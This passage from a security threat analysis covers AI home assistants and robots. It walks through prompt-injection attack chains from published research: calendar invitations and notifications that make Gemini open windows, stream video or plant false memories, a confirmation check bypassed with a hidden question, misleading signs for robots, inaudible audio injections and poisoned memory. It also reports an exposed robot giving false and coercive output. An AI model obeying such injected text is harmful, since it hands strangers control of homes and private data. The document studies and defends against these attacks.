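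A reviewer who reads "processed on the device" in a threat table should ask for a list of all data that can still leave it: messages, backups, error reports, requests sent to a larger model, and the live view. A packet capture during a day of normal use will show whether the list omits a destination. The reviewer should repeat the test after each major update, because an update can add a new route to the cloud without a hardware change.

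## Prompt injection: how outside content gives the assistant orders

A packet capture can show that the owner's calendar data left the house, but not that a stranger's letter caused the transfer, because the data travels by a permitted route. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on protecting robots controlled by language models, lists routes for injected instructions, including direct text, writing read by a camera, transcribed speech, web pages and stored memory. On the example device, the routes to trace are writing in view of the lens (C1), sound (C2), invitations and messages (C3) and long-term memory (C4). The most complete attacks on a product in everyday use came through C3.

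### C3: an invitation that opens the windows

On the example device, the path is:

1. An outsider sends an invitation with instructions in its title, which reaches the calendar through F15.
2. The owner asks for tomorrow's appointments, and the title enters the prompt through F5.
3. The model treats the title as a request and calls the unlock tool through F7.
4. The tool service sends the command through F10 and F11, and the door opens.

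In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) carried out a similar attack chain against Google's Gemini assistant, using their own accounts, phones and home appliances. The attacker needed a laptop and the victim's email address, but no knowledge of the model's internals.

Gemini's design put one obstacle in the way. A central model plans the work and hands it to agents, each with tools for one service, such as the calendar or the home. Only the central model may start an agent, so text in the calendar could not call the home agent directly. The researchers got round this with a delay:

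1. The user asks about the week's events, and the calendar agent returns their titles to the central model.
2. One title contains an instruction to wait until the user says something ordinary, such as "thanks".
3. The user thanks the assistant.
4. The central model starts the home agent, which opens the windows.

The same method switched on a boiler and the lights. On an Android phone, it opened a link that started the Zoom app and streamed live video of the user into the attacker's meeting. Another version put the titles of six meetings into a web address and opened it, which sent them to a server that logs every request. The delay also hides the cause, because a reviewer who reads only the last exchange in the log sees a polite message from the user followed by the window opening.

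Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 outcomes of the attack on video but did not report how often it succeeds. The attack also depends on a Google Calendar setting, which can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. The known-senders setting would keep out most strangers but not a former partner or a colleague.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google replied that the techniques were "theoretical", although the videos show them working. It also announced confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions.

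### How a misunderstood "yes" reopened the attack

*Gemini's Secret Affair*, a June 2026 report by the security company SafeBreach, describes a second attempt after those repairs, in which the instructions arrived in phone notifications. Anyone who can send the victim a text or WhatsApp message can put words in a notification, and Gemini processes them when the user asks to hear new notifications.

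The fixes worked at first. Gemini refused every instruction to wait for a "yes" or "thanks" and then open the window. It did open the window if it had asked first and the user had agreed. The researcher inferred that Google's check compared the assistant's last output with the user's last reply to see whether the reply could be answering a question.

The attack therefore had to get the question into Gemini's output without the user understanding it. In one version, Gemini's output contained the question in a language the user did not speak, followed by a harmless question in English. In another, the question was the text of a link, which Gemini displayed but did not read aloud. When the user answered "yes" to the harmless question, the check matched that answer to the request for permission.

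This brought back the opened windows and the Zoom video. It also made Gemini save a false name for the user in long-term memory and set up a task to read out recent messages every evening, neither of which the delayed instructions had achieved. SafeBreach reported the findings on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that an improved content classifier had stopped these attacks. The report gives no success rate for the bypass and mentions no change to how Gemini connects a "yes" with an action.

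### C1: writing in view of the lens

The path through the camera needs only a stamp:

1. An outsider posts a letter that contains instructions for the assistant.
2. The owner holds it up and asks what the sender wants, and the unit sends a frame through F2 and F4.
3. The model treats the letter's text as a request and calls a tool that the owner did not ask for.

A poster or a printed T-shirt could have the same effect in a picture that the owner asked for on other grounds.

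The best evidence of prompt injection in the physical world comes from robots. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, wrote software that searches for the sign most likely to change a vision model's decision. It chooses the wording first, then the visual details, such as colour. The attacker knows the model's standing instructions and can send it test queries, but cannot see inside it. The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL.

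UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* describes a physical test in which a small robot car drove through the corridors of a university building. Another vehicle blocked the way, so the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o chose to go ahead in 4 per cent of the tests with no sign, 88 per cent with a printed sign on the other vehicle, and 93 per cent with a printed sign beside the route. The corresponding figures for InternVL were 17, 54 and 42 per cent.

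GPT-4o's written reasoning included the risk of a collision but still used the sign as evidence that moving was safe. Asking a model to consider safety before it acts is therefore a weak defence. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in tests on driving images, so a household might not recognise such a sign as a command.

These results only partly apply to a tabletop assistant. The robot was already choosing between stopping and going on, and the sign changed which one it chose. A letter that makes an assistant unlock a door has to introduce an action that nobody was considering, which may be harder.

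Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, studied where to put the text. Their attacker can enter the room, photograph it and leave an object there, such as a whiteboard. A language model suggests a place where the object will look natural and the text will affect other models. In real rooms and outdoors, the text misled GPT-4o-mini in 56 per cent of the frames and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 52 per cent. In the home, the figures were 76 and 56 per cent. The 216 frames included digitally altered copies, such as ones with blur or changed lighting, and the researchers sent them directly to the models, not through a consumer device. An attack succeeded if the model described the scene falsely. This is harmful to someone who relies on the assistant to describe a room, but the tests did not involve tool use.

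*Evil Vizier* (Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a product, Ray-Ban Meta glasses. When the researchers put a misleading sticker on a packet of biscuits, the glasses named the wrong brand and calorie count. When a screen showed an instruction to announce a shop's discount, the glasses did so instead of describing the screen. The researchers had no access to Meta's model. The paper gives single examples and no success rates.

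Their attack on Meta's Quest 3 headset relied on malicious code in a software library that an app developer had included, so a sign alone would not have been enough. The code detected the hand gesture that starts a question, waited 1.1 seconds and sent its own question, so that the second answer played over the first. For the example device, this result is a reason to check third-party code, but not to raise the estimate for C1.

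### C2: speech and altered sound

The simplest version of C2 uses ordinary speech:

1. An outsider gets sound into the room, by shouting through a window or through the soundtrack of a video.
2. The microphones pick up the wake word and a command, which the unit sends through F2.
3. Speech recognition turns them into text, and the assembler enters that text as the owner's request.
4. The model calls the tool.

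Here the hostile text replaces the owner's request instead of appearing alongside it, as it would in a letter. Defences that trust the request and distrust everything else do not help, because they treat the hostile text as the request.

Wang and colleagues describe the failure formally. The system estimates who spoke (ŝ) and whom they were addressing (d̂). A policy P then decides whether to allow an action u in the context c. The true speaker and addressee are s\* and d\*. An attack succeeds when

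P(ŝ, d̂, u, c) = 1 although P(s\*, d\*, u, c) = 0

An assistant can carry out a command it should refuse because it misidentifies the speaker or wrongly treats speech as addressed to it. A recording or imitation of the owner's voice can cause the first error, and a television character who says the wake word can cause the second. The policy can also be at fault, for instance if it lets any voice unlock the door. Studies have mostly examined these failures one at a time, and few follow a spoken attack through to a real action.

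Sound can also contain instructions that people do not notice. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called AudioHijack. The attacker alters a recording that the user later asks the assistant to process, such as a meeting or a piece of music. The attacker cannot hear or change the user's request, but knows the model's architecture and all its weights, as anyone can with an open model.

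The method changes the recording in small steps, each making the model more likely to produce a chosen response. It shapes the changes to resemble room echo, so the recording sounds normal apart from some reverberation. To make one recording work with many requests, the researchers trained it on 100 requests and tested it on 100 others. Across 13 open models, the attack succeeded on average 79 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of misbehaviour.

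Three of the models could use tools. In the hardest test, the altered sound had to make the model list the user's calendar and then email it to the attacker. This worked in 95 per cent of trials on Ultravox, 83 per cent on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 59 per cent on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, which often prompted the user to confirm before sending.

The researchers then sent recordings that had worked on their own copies to three commercial voice models from Microsoft and Mistral. Attempts to make the models misuse tools succeeded in 58, 65 and 41 per cent of trials. The lowest figure came from a model whose language component differed from the one the recordings were made for. The researchers sent the audio files over the internet instead of playing them through a loudspeaker to a device across a room, and Wang and colleagues note that success over the air varies with the room, the device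 and the distance.

AudioHijack targets models that process sound directly. The example device turns speech into text first, which would probably remove much of the hidden signal. Some risk would remain, because older attacks have made speech recognisers transcribe words that nobody said. But the false words would appear in the transcript, where a reviewer could find them.

### C4: an instruction that waits in memory

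C4 begins like one of the other three and ends much later:

1. A message contains a sentence worded like a household preference.
2. While summarising the messages, the model calls the tool that saves a memory, and the sentence goes into P8 through F8.
3. Days later, the assembler adds that memory to the prompt for an unrelated request, through F5.
4. The model acts on it.

The attacker does nothing after the first step, and the memory remains even if the message is deleted. SafeBreach points out that Gemini's memory is tied to the user's account, so a notification on a phone could also influence a smart speaker.

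In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) show how the owner can unknowingly complete such an attack. An attacker emails a tip about a daily health check for the computer, including a web address. The agent summarises the email and stores a note of it. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email. The agent finds the note and creates a daily task that reports to the attacker's address. Only the owner may create scheduled tasks, and the owner did ask for this one, so the permission check passes.

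Maloyan and Namiot traced this path through the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, but they have not yet measured how often models would comply. There is even less evidence on voice assistants. Researchers have poisoned the memories of text-based agents in several ways, but according to Wang and colleagues they have rarely tried it on agents that take audio input. In a shared kitchen, the assistant may also save what a guest said as if the owner had said it.

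The maker can limit C4 by restricting the assistant's memory to a few fixed fields, such as a name and a preferred temperature, so that most instructions cannot be stored. This makes the assistant somewhat less useful, because it needs free text to remember that the cat is on a diet. If the maker keeps free text, each entry needs a label showing its origin, and the owner should see new entries before they take effect.

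### Misuse outside laboratories

All these attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and none of the studies reports a victim. In 2025, Nassi and colleagues listed "the minimal occurrences of such attacks in the wild" among the reasons companies rated the danger as low, without giving a count.

The lack of reported cases is evidence that such attacks were uncommon, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for burglary, because victims may not realise they were attacked. The log records an injected command under the owner's account, and family members who find a window open will usually blame one another. Still, the attacks may really have been rare, because criminals have easier methods that already work, such as using leaked passwords. Attacks could quickly become common once somebody finds a way to profit, since sending an invitation to a thousand people takes little more effort than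 sending it to one.

### Marking, training and filtering

Makers mark outside text, train the model to resist injected instructions, and usually add a classifier, a separate model that screens text for instructions. All three defences look strong against a fixed list of known attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence and repeatedly improved. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In one method, a language model proposed variations of an attack, a program scored them, and the best became the starting point for the next round. The table gives the results for defences against prompt injection, mostly from AgentDojo, a test suite in which an assistant uses tools while handling outside text.

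| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off parts of the prompt that deserve different trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Above 90% |
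| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Repeats the run with a harmless request and flags tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The first two defences had let through as little as 1 per cent of the suite's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2 per cent. Many successful attacks did not look like attacks. They presented the harmful action as a step that company policy required before the user's task, and a classifier strict enough to catch that would also block many honest messages.

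Unlike the sender of a letter, the attackers had plenty of computing power and could see from the classifiers' confidence scores how close each attempt had come. The percentages are therefore best read as what a determined attacker can reach. But in a competition that gave attackers less feedback, more than 500 participants together still beat every defence they faced. An attacker can also buy the example device and practise on it.

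Filters for pictures and sound did no better. Li and Chen told the models to ignore instructions in the image, which lowered the attacks' success rate in simulated scenes from about 64 per cent to between 43 and 49 per cent. A detector that prompted the model to report any instructions in a frame missed every injection and raised false alarms on 14 per cent of clean frames.

For AudioHijack, Chen and colleagues asked the model to check its own answer against the user's request, which caught 28 per cent of the attacks. A detector that measured how much attention the model paid to the recording, compared with the request, caught 93 per cent. When the researchers changed the attack to draw less of the model's attention, the detection rate fell to 69 per cent, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points.

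Even a small failure rate adds up if the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each malicious invitation has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends a hundred has a 63 per cent chance that at least one will work. Filters are still worth having because they stop copied and careless attacks with little effort, but they should not be relied on to prevent a message from opening a door lock.

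### Confirmation, and why it is weaker by voice

A confirmation step works even when the model has been completely misled, as long as the person understands the question and their answer applies only to that question. SafeBreach's attack broke both conditions.

Speech makes both harder to meet. The owner can't reread a spoken question, and someone who is cooking or driving is only half listening. Gemini opens the microphone automatically after asking a question, which encourages a quick reply. A bare "yes" doesn't identify what the speaker is agreeing to, and may come from a child or the television. The text the system checks can also differ from what the owner heard, as it did with the link that wasn't read aloud.

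A screen can show the action, the door it affects and the message that prompted it, and keep them visible until someone decides. This helps only if the model doesn't write the text on the screen. On the example device, the tool service (P9) should build the question from the actual tool call, in fixed wording, and send it to the owner's phone, so that the model can't reword "Unlock the front door?" as something milder.

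Maloyan and Namiot offer a way to tie the answer to the action. The system hashes the details of the call, as a maker does with a software update, to get a fingerprint:

δ = H(type of action, inputs that led to it, arguments, target, owner's device)

An approval contains this fingerprint, expires after a set time and works only once. It arrives over a separate channel that the model cannot write to. If the owner approves turning on a light, the tool service refuses a request to unlock the door because the fingerprint does not match.

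People also approve things out of habit. If the assistant asks for confirmation ten times a day, the owner will soon press "yes" without reading, so the maker should require it only for actions that are hard to undo, such as unlocking, sending and saving to memory, and not for controlling lights. A product without a screen could require the owner to say the action aloud, as in "unlock the front door". This would have prevented the misunderstood "yes", but it would not stop a recording that contains the whole phrase.

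### Limiting tools after outside content arrives

A maker can reduce the number of confirmation questions by having the assistant ask only when outside text could have influenced the action. Nassi and colleagues propose that once a tool has brought in outside data, the assistant should not save memories or start other agents without the user's confirmation. Under this rule, the tool service on the example device would withdraw the unlock, send and save tools as soon as an invitation or a camera frame entered the prompt.

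The rule has to last longer than one exchange. The delayed attack worked because the hostile title was still in the conversation when the user said "thanks". The tools should stay withdrawn until the maker's software has removed the outside text from the prompt, along with everything the model wrote after reading it.

Memory makes this harder, since text can leave the conversation and return. Maloyan and Namiot therefore attach source labels to every item. If the system makes a new item from items b₁ to bₙ, the new one inherits all their labels:

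Π(new) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(bᵢ) ∪ Π(bᵢ))

Here τ(bᵢ) is the set of labels an item received on arrival, and Π(bᵢ) is the set it has inherited. A summary of a stranger's email therefore still counts as partly the stranger's, however the model words it. In the health-check example, the scheduled task would inherit the email's label, and the system would show the owner that particular web address and ask for approval, which the owner might still give.

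The paper proves that the gate is sound if seven conditions hold in the surrounding system. A maker can easily break one of them by adding a route that skips the labels. The published code covers five of the ten places where the system has to check, and it has not yet been tested against live attacks. The labels also spread quickly. Once the assistant has read one message, everything it does in that conversation counts as influenced, so the questions return.

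Nassi and colleagues also suggest running the request twice, with and without the outside data, and asking the user to confirm if the resulting actions differ. If a hostile title changes the actions, it does so only in the run that includes it, so the system would detect the difference. But an honest request such as "accept the invitation from my sister" also produces different actions, so this check too would often interrupt legitimate use.

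### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL, a stricter design from 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. This planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model reads the outside text and returns values such as a date or a name, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

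For example, a user asks the assistant to lock the front door and read out tomorrow's appointments. The planning model writes three steps: lock the door, fetch the appointments, and speak them. The hostile appointment title arrives during the second step, when the plan is already fixed. It can change what the assistant says in the third step, but it can't add a fourth step that unlocks the door.

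Simpler designs follow the same idea. In one, the model only picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the action's results. In another, it must choose all its tool calls before it reads any outside content. These designs suit a device with few functions, and a maker can test them more thoroughly than a model's judgement.

The separation has three weak points on the example device:

- Some requests hand the decision to the outside text. If the owner holds up a letter and says "do what it asks", no plan is possible until a model has read it. The assistant has to read first, propose an action and get the owner's approval.
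- The planning model trusts the request, so a voice from the television (C2) becomes the plan. A maker has to treat speaker recognition, and a limit on what any voice may do, as a separate defence.
- Many assistants add memories to every request to make it more personal. If these go to the planning model, C4 bypasses the whole arrangement. Only entries that the owner wrote or approved should go there.

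The values can also be false. If the owner asks the assistant to send the plumber's bill to the address in the latest message, the plan is sound, but the address may be the attacker's. CaMeL's policy check is meant for such cases, but it works only as well as the rules the maker has written.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from 2025, gives designers a quick test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

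- It processes input that an outsider could control.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Like David C's worst-case advice, the rule is designed to limit the harm, on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

The request to lock the door and read the appointments has all three properties, because invitations come from outsiders, the calendar is private and the lock is a physical control. The maker can split the request into two sessions, one that locks the door and contains no outside text, and a second that reads the calendar and has no tools that change anything. Malicious instructions in an invitation's title could then make the assistant say something false, but could not operate the lock.

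The rule is very demanding for a device with an open microphone if it is applied strictly. Anyone in the room can speak to the device, so it is always exposed to untrusted input and would have to give up either access to private data or the ability to act. A maker who treats recognised voices as trusted input should record this as an exception to the rule, along with the chance that the device mistakes a recording for the owner. Memory needs similar care, because a sentence saved from an outside source brings untrusted input into a later session that appears to have none.

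Limiting an assistant to two properties doesn't remove all harm either. An assistant that reads outside text and private data but has no tools can still be led to mention tomorrow's medical appointment aloud in front of a guest.

### Testing the model in the product

The tests of adaptive attacks on defences used models from 2025 and earlier, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, and the robot tests used GPT-4o. A newer model may resist many of those attacks, so the old percentages are a poor guide to how often it will fail. A supplier's low failure rate is also a poor guide if it comes from testing a fixed list of known attacks. The reviewer should ask whether the testers knew the defence, how many attempts they had, and whether they could change their approach after each failure.

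The team should also run its own test on the finished product, because the supplier tested a model without this lock and memory. It can give a few people a unit and a description of every defence, then allow them several days to try to open the door using only a letter, a sound, an invitation or an earlier memory. It should count an attack as successful when the command reaches the lock. The model's reply is a less reliable measure, because the model may refuse aloud and call the tool anyway, or repeat the hostile text and do nothing. For C4, the testers should delete the original message, wait a week and check again.

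## How the three threats differ and how one leads to another

A front door lock's record looks the same whether a stranger opened the door by using the owner's password, running code on the device or putting instructions in a calendar invitation. The manufacturer needs to know which method was used because the fixes have little in common.

| | Takeover (A) | Unauthorised sensor access (B) | Prompt injection (C) |
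|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker starts | On the internet, within radio range, or with the unit in hand | Often inside already, with an account or a staff login | Anywhere the assistant reads, sees or hears |
| What must already be true | A password has leaked, the software has a flaw, or the server skips a check | The device or the cloud has recordings, and the rules or a fault let the wrong person reach them | The assistant processes outside content and has a tool worth misusing |
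| Whose authority the attacker uses | The owner's or the maker's | Usually the viewer's own | The assistant's, which the owner gave it |
| Homes that one attack reaches | One, or every unit on the server (A3) | One (B1), or thousands (B3) | A fraction of those who receive the text |
| What the victim notices | Often nothing | Perhaps a light | An odd remark, or an action nobody requested |
| What the logs show | An unfamiliar login, or one credential used on many units | Ordinary viewing by a permitted account | An ordinary request and a valid tool call |
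| Who can repair it | Mostly the maker | The maker, or whoever controls the account | The maker and the model's supplier |
| Whether the repair lasts | Usually, for that flaw | Until someone grants access again | Until someone rewords the attack |

### Whose authority the attacker uses

A request can pass the vendor cloud's check of credential, account and action and still be wrong, as a fuller rule shows:

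legitimate = allowed AND agreed AND wanted

"Allowed" means that the cloud's check approved the request, "agreed" means that everyone in the recording accepts that this viewer gets it, and "wanted" means that the owner meant this action to happen. Ordinary access control checks only whether a request is allowed.

In a takeover, an attacker gains access that should be denied. The attacker poses as the owner, runs code that bypasses the authorisation check, or finds a server that omits part of the check, as DJI's did.

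Unauthorised sensor access often doesn't require bypassing an access check. A former partner who opens the live view passes every check the maker wrote. Some makers have also set checks so loose that strangers could pass them. Bondu, which sells a talking plush toy, had a web console for children's conversations. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, Thacker (2026) reports that a fellow researcher, and then Thacker, logged in to it with an ordinary Google account. They could read every child's transcripts, along with names, birth dates, family members and the goals parents had set. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) puts the total at about 50,000 chats and notes that reading them took no actual hacking.

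A letter from Senator Blackburn's office describes a case in which not even a login was needed. Congressional staff captured the network traffic of a Miko 3 toy robot and found what appeared to be all of the toy's spoken replies, which anyone could download. The files contained only the toy's side of each conversation, but a reply can reveal much about the question.

In a prompt injection, the request is correctly allowed because the owner's own assistant makes it. The request is unwanted, but the cloud's check doesn't cover that.

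### Why a mitigation for one category rarely helps with another

Most mitigations correct only one of the three terms. An ownership check blocks other customers, but not the former partner, whose account is linked to the unit, or the misled assistant, which acts for a linked account. A guest may learn from a recording light that someone is watching, but the light does not secure the lock.

A confirmation step checks whether the owner wanted an action. It can't stop a faulty cache from delivering a clip to the wrong house, because the model makes no tool call. It also can't stop an attacker's code on the unit from sending radio commands to the lock, because those commands never pass through the tool service (P9).

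Measures that act close to the harm protect against more of the threats. A closed lens cover stops a hacker, a former partner and a misled model from getting a picture. A product that can't unlock doors stops all three from opening the door through it, but if the maker only removes the model's unlock tool, someone with the owner's password can still open the door through the app. Each such measure takes a function away from the owner, so a maker can use only a few of them and still needs separate defences at the start of each attack path.

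### How many homes one attack reaches

A missing check in the vendor cloud usually exposes every unit that depends on that server. A former partner reaches one home. The reach of an injection depends on the number of messages sent (n), the share of recipients who ask the assistant to read them (a) and the share of those attempts that succeed (p):

homes reached = n × a × p

Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 invitations, a fifth of the recipients ask about their calendar, and the attack works on 2 per cent of those who ask. The attacker reaches 40 homes but can't choose which 40, which matters a lot to someone pursuing a particular person but hardly at all to a fraudster.

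Mass attacks also no longer need research into each victim. SafeBreach didn't need to know any names to have Gemini announce a false message from one of the user's real contacts, because the injected text instructed Gemini to use the first name it found among the waiting notifications.

### What people notice and what the logs show

Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed* describes a flaw that the security lab Modux found in a small home robot. An attacker could drive the robot around, record video and speak through it without the owner knowing. A careful intruder can avoid speaking, but prompt injection more often leaves something odd behind, such as an open window.

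The maker can detect a type A3 takeover from its logs even when every message is valid. A household's credential is normally used for one or two units, whereas Azdoufal's program catalogued 6,700 devices in nine minutes, about 12 a second. An alarm that counts units per credential would have gone off almost at once. The same alarm would not detect a former partner, whose viewing looks like an owner's ordinary use. To detect prompt injection, the maker has to log the source of each piece of text in the prompt alongside the tool call.

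### Eiliko: a weak server and a rewritten memory

Eiliko is a small robot from Energize Lab that talks with children and adults through a language model. In October 2026, The Verge published an investigation of its security. The researcher was again Azdoufal. LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026), a Greek news report, names the journalist as Sean Hollister, who had also covered the Romo.

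Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the whole active fleet of 68,000 robots, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). The service had analysed what people told the robot to build user profiles covering their ages, jobs, relationships and personality traits. More than 31,000 of these profiles belonged to children. Another described a 52-year-old customer service worker who felt isolated and had difficulty trusting family members. A search for "suicide" brought up passages from users asking about death.

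Photographs of children and short audio recordings were stored at publicly accessible web addresses, and some of the images were unencrypted. One of Eiliko's larger sibling products has a camera. Most of the audio files TechSpot described were brief commands, but a longer one had a baby crying in the background.

To test Azdoufal's access with a new conversation, the reporter Hollister bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. When Hollister asked whether it passed on what it heard, the device answered, "Your secrets are safe with me," but Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

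Azdoufal then changed the robot's memory and the way its model responded. The robot began calling the reporter Martha, made up a fatal car crash involving the reporter's parents and argued that the Earth is flat. Some safeguards held. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car and avoided the question of whether vaccines cause autism. In a later test, after the reporter reconnected the toy to the internet, it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands.

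The evidence is strongest for reading conversations and for manipulating one robot, whose owner had agreed to the test. Azdoufal said that an attacker could change the whole fleet at once. This is plausible with a shared server, but nobody demonstrated it. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure.

On the example device, the equivalent chain runs from A3 to B3 and C4:

1. An attacker gets into the vendor cloud and can read and change other customers' data.
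2. The attacker copies transcripts and pictures from the recordings store (P5).
3. The attacker writes a false entry into long-term memory (P8).
4. The prompt assembler adds the entry to the next request through F5, and the model acts on it.

In step 3 the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model to save anything, so they bypass any request for the owner's approval that the tool service makes before saving a memory. The maker could have the owner's phone sign each approved entry and have the assembler reject entries without a valid signature. That would help if the attacker could write only to the memory store, but it would fail if they also controlled the assembler or the maker's standing instructions. Azdoufal's changes to Eiliko apparently went beyond its memory.

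### From a text message to live video

SafeBreach's attack on Gemini runs the other way, from category C to the harm of category B. Once the user's misunderstood "yes" had authorised a tool, the rest of the chain depended on a web link:

1. The injected text tells Gemini to open a web address.
2. Gemini looks the address up in Safe Browsing, Google's database of dangerous sites, and finds nothing against it.
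3. The site redirects to an address that opens the Zoom app, and Gemini follows without asking.
4. Zoom joins the attacker's meeting and streams the phone's video.

Google had added the check in step 2 after the calendar attacks. It correctly assessed the address it examined but didn't cover where that address led. A safe rating is also easy to get. SafeBreach found that Safe Browsing rates a domain as safe once it has served harmless pages for a while. For the demonstration, the researcher set the test phone to connect to a local server instead of the real safebreach.com. A real attacker would need their own domain with a safe rating and a victim with Zoom installed.

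The attack combines Gemini's permission to open links with Zoom's permission to use the camera, so Gemini itself needs no camera tool. Nassi and colleagues call this on-device lateral movement, by analogy with an intruder who moves from one computer in an office to the next. A reviewer who lists only the model's own tools will miss the attack, so the review should also list what each tool can start.

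The example device needs no second app for this, because a stranger's message could lead the model to take a picture with one tool and send it to the stranger with another. Each call is harmless in many ordinary requests, so the tool service has to check the two calls together. The unit's light would come on when the picture is taken, which gives the household some chance of noticing.

### Other links between the categories

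An injection can also lead to a takeover. Suppose the maker sends login codes by text message. An attacker starts a password reset for the owner's account, then sends a message whose hidden instructions tell the assistant to forward the code. If the assistant does so, C3 has led to A1, and the attacker no longer needs the model. The maker can prevent this by using passkeys, or by keeping messages that contain login codes out of the prompt.

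An attacker can use stolen recordings to prepare either of the other two attacks. A video frame from the kitchen may show a Wi-Fi password on the fridge, which gives a nearby attacker the access to the home network that A2 requires. A profile like those on Eiliko's server would help an attacker write a prompt injection in the words a family uses. Filters have more trouble catching such text because it resembles the legitimate messages they must let through.

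### Filing a threat that fits two categories

If a team files the Romo under both takeover and sensor access, it counts one flaw twice and may give the repair to two people or to nobody. It can avoid this with a rule in three parts:

- File the threat by the first trust boundary that the attacker breaks.
- Record the harm in a separate column.
- Link the row to any other row that the attack leads into.

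Several kinds of attack can break the same boundary, so the power gained there decides the category. Command over units makes it a takeover, recordings alone make it sensor access, and text that gains authority in the prompt makes it an injection. Mapped onto the example device, the three cases come out as follows:

| Case | First boundary broken | Filed under | Harm | Linked rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
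| DJI Romo | T2: the relay accepts one robot's token for all | A3 | Strangers can get floor plans and, by Azdoufal's account, live video and sound | B3 |
| Eiliko | T2 or T6, depending on whether the attacker poses as a robot or as the app | A3 | Strangers read conversations and change what the robot tells a child | B3, C4 |
| Streaming attack | T3: a message's text gains the force of a request | C3 | A stranger watches live video | None |

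The empty cell in the last row is a reason to keep the harm column. The streaming attack fits none of B1 to B4 because it involves no app login, employee, server fault or false wake-up. A reviewer looking for every way a stranger could watch the household needs to search the harm column, because a search of category B would miss this attack.

The rule is harder to apply when nobody breaks a boundary. In B1, a former partner passes T6 with a valid login, so the team has to file the case by the first boundary that the recording crosses without the agreement of someone in it. In C2, speech from a television crosses T1, which has no access control to break. The speech gains authority only at T3, so the team should file the case there.

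A row may also have to be reclassified as more is learned about a flaw. Someone who had seen only Eiliko's transcripts would have filed the flaw under B3, then moved it to A3 on learning that the memory had been rewritten. Viewing files on an open server doesn't give anyone control of a toy, but a login that can read records may also be able to change them. To avoid underrating such a flaw, the team should test what else the same access permits before filing the row.

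If the maker closes the server flaw and marks A3 as fixed, any false memory an attacker has already planted stays in P8. The linked C4 row should therefore remain open until someone has checked the stored memories.

### Repair times compared

Disclosures with dates allow a rough comparison:

| Case | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo's message broker (A3) | Late January 2026, when DJI says it found the flaw | 10 February, second update | About two weeks |
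| Shark vacuums (A3) | 1 March 2026, researcher's report | 20 July, patch | 141 days |
| Unitree robots (A2) | May 2025, first contact | Fixes still unreleased on 29 September | More than 120 days |
| Ring's staff access (B2) | August 2017, end of one employee's viewing | February 2019, consent rule for most staff | About 18 months |
| Drilled-out light on Meta's glasses (B) | October 2025, press report | July 2026, update | About nine months |
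| Gemini, calendar invitations (C3) | 22 February 2025, researchers' report | 26 June, Google's statement that defences were in place | At most 124 days |
| Gemini, notifications (C3) | 17 August 2025, SafeBreach's report | 14 November, Google's confirmation | 89 days |

Seven cases can't show which category takes longest, especially as their timings start and end at different events. DJI's starts with its own discovery, and a journalist was pressing the company by the end. Google had asked Nassi and colleagues for 90 days to deploy its first defences, so the 89 days in the second case may reflect a customary deadline as much as the difficulty of the work.

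The threats differ partly in who has to fix them. DJI could repair its own servers, whereas Unitree's flaw is in the robots themselves. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum. Ring had to change who could see what across the company, which a software patch alone can't do. Even a fast repair can't retrieve a recording that someone has already copied.

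The categories differ more clearly in how long a repair holds. After a maker adds a missing ownership check, the same request fails every time, and an outsider can confirm this by testing with two accounts. Other flaws may remain. TBPN Digest's *Sammy Azdoufal found a master key in his DJI vacuum* (2026), a secondhand summary, reported in late February that DJI had left two flaws unfixed, one of which still gave indirect access to other owners' video.

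Rewording the calendar attacks was enough to get past Google's defences. SafeBreach reported the bypass, which used the same assistant and many of the same tools, 52 days after Google's statement. The improved classifier that followed may not stop another rewording. For a row in category C, the date when someone last tried to adapt the attack is therefore more informative than the date of the fix.

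## Rating likelihood and impact

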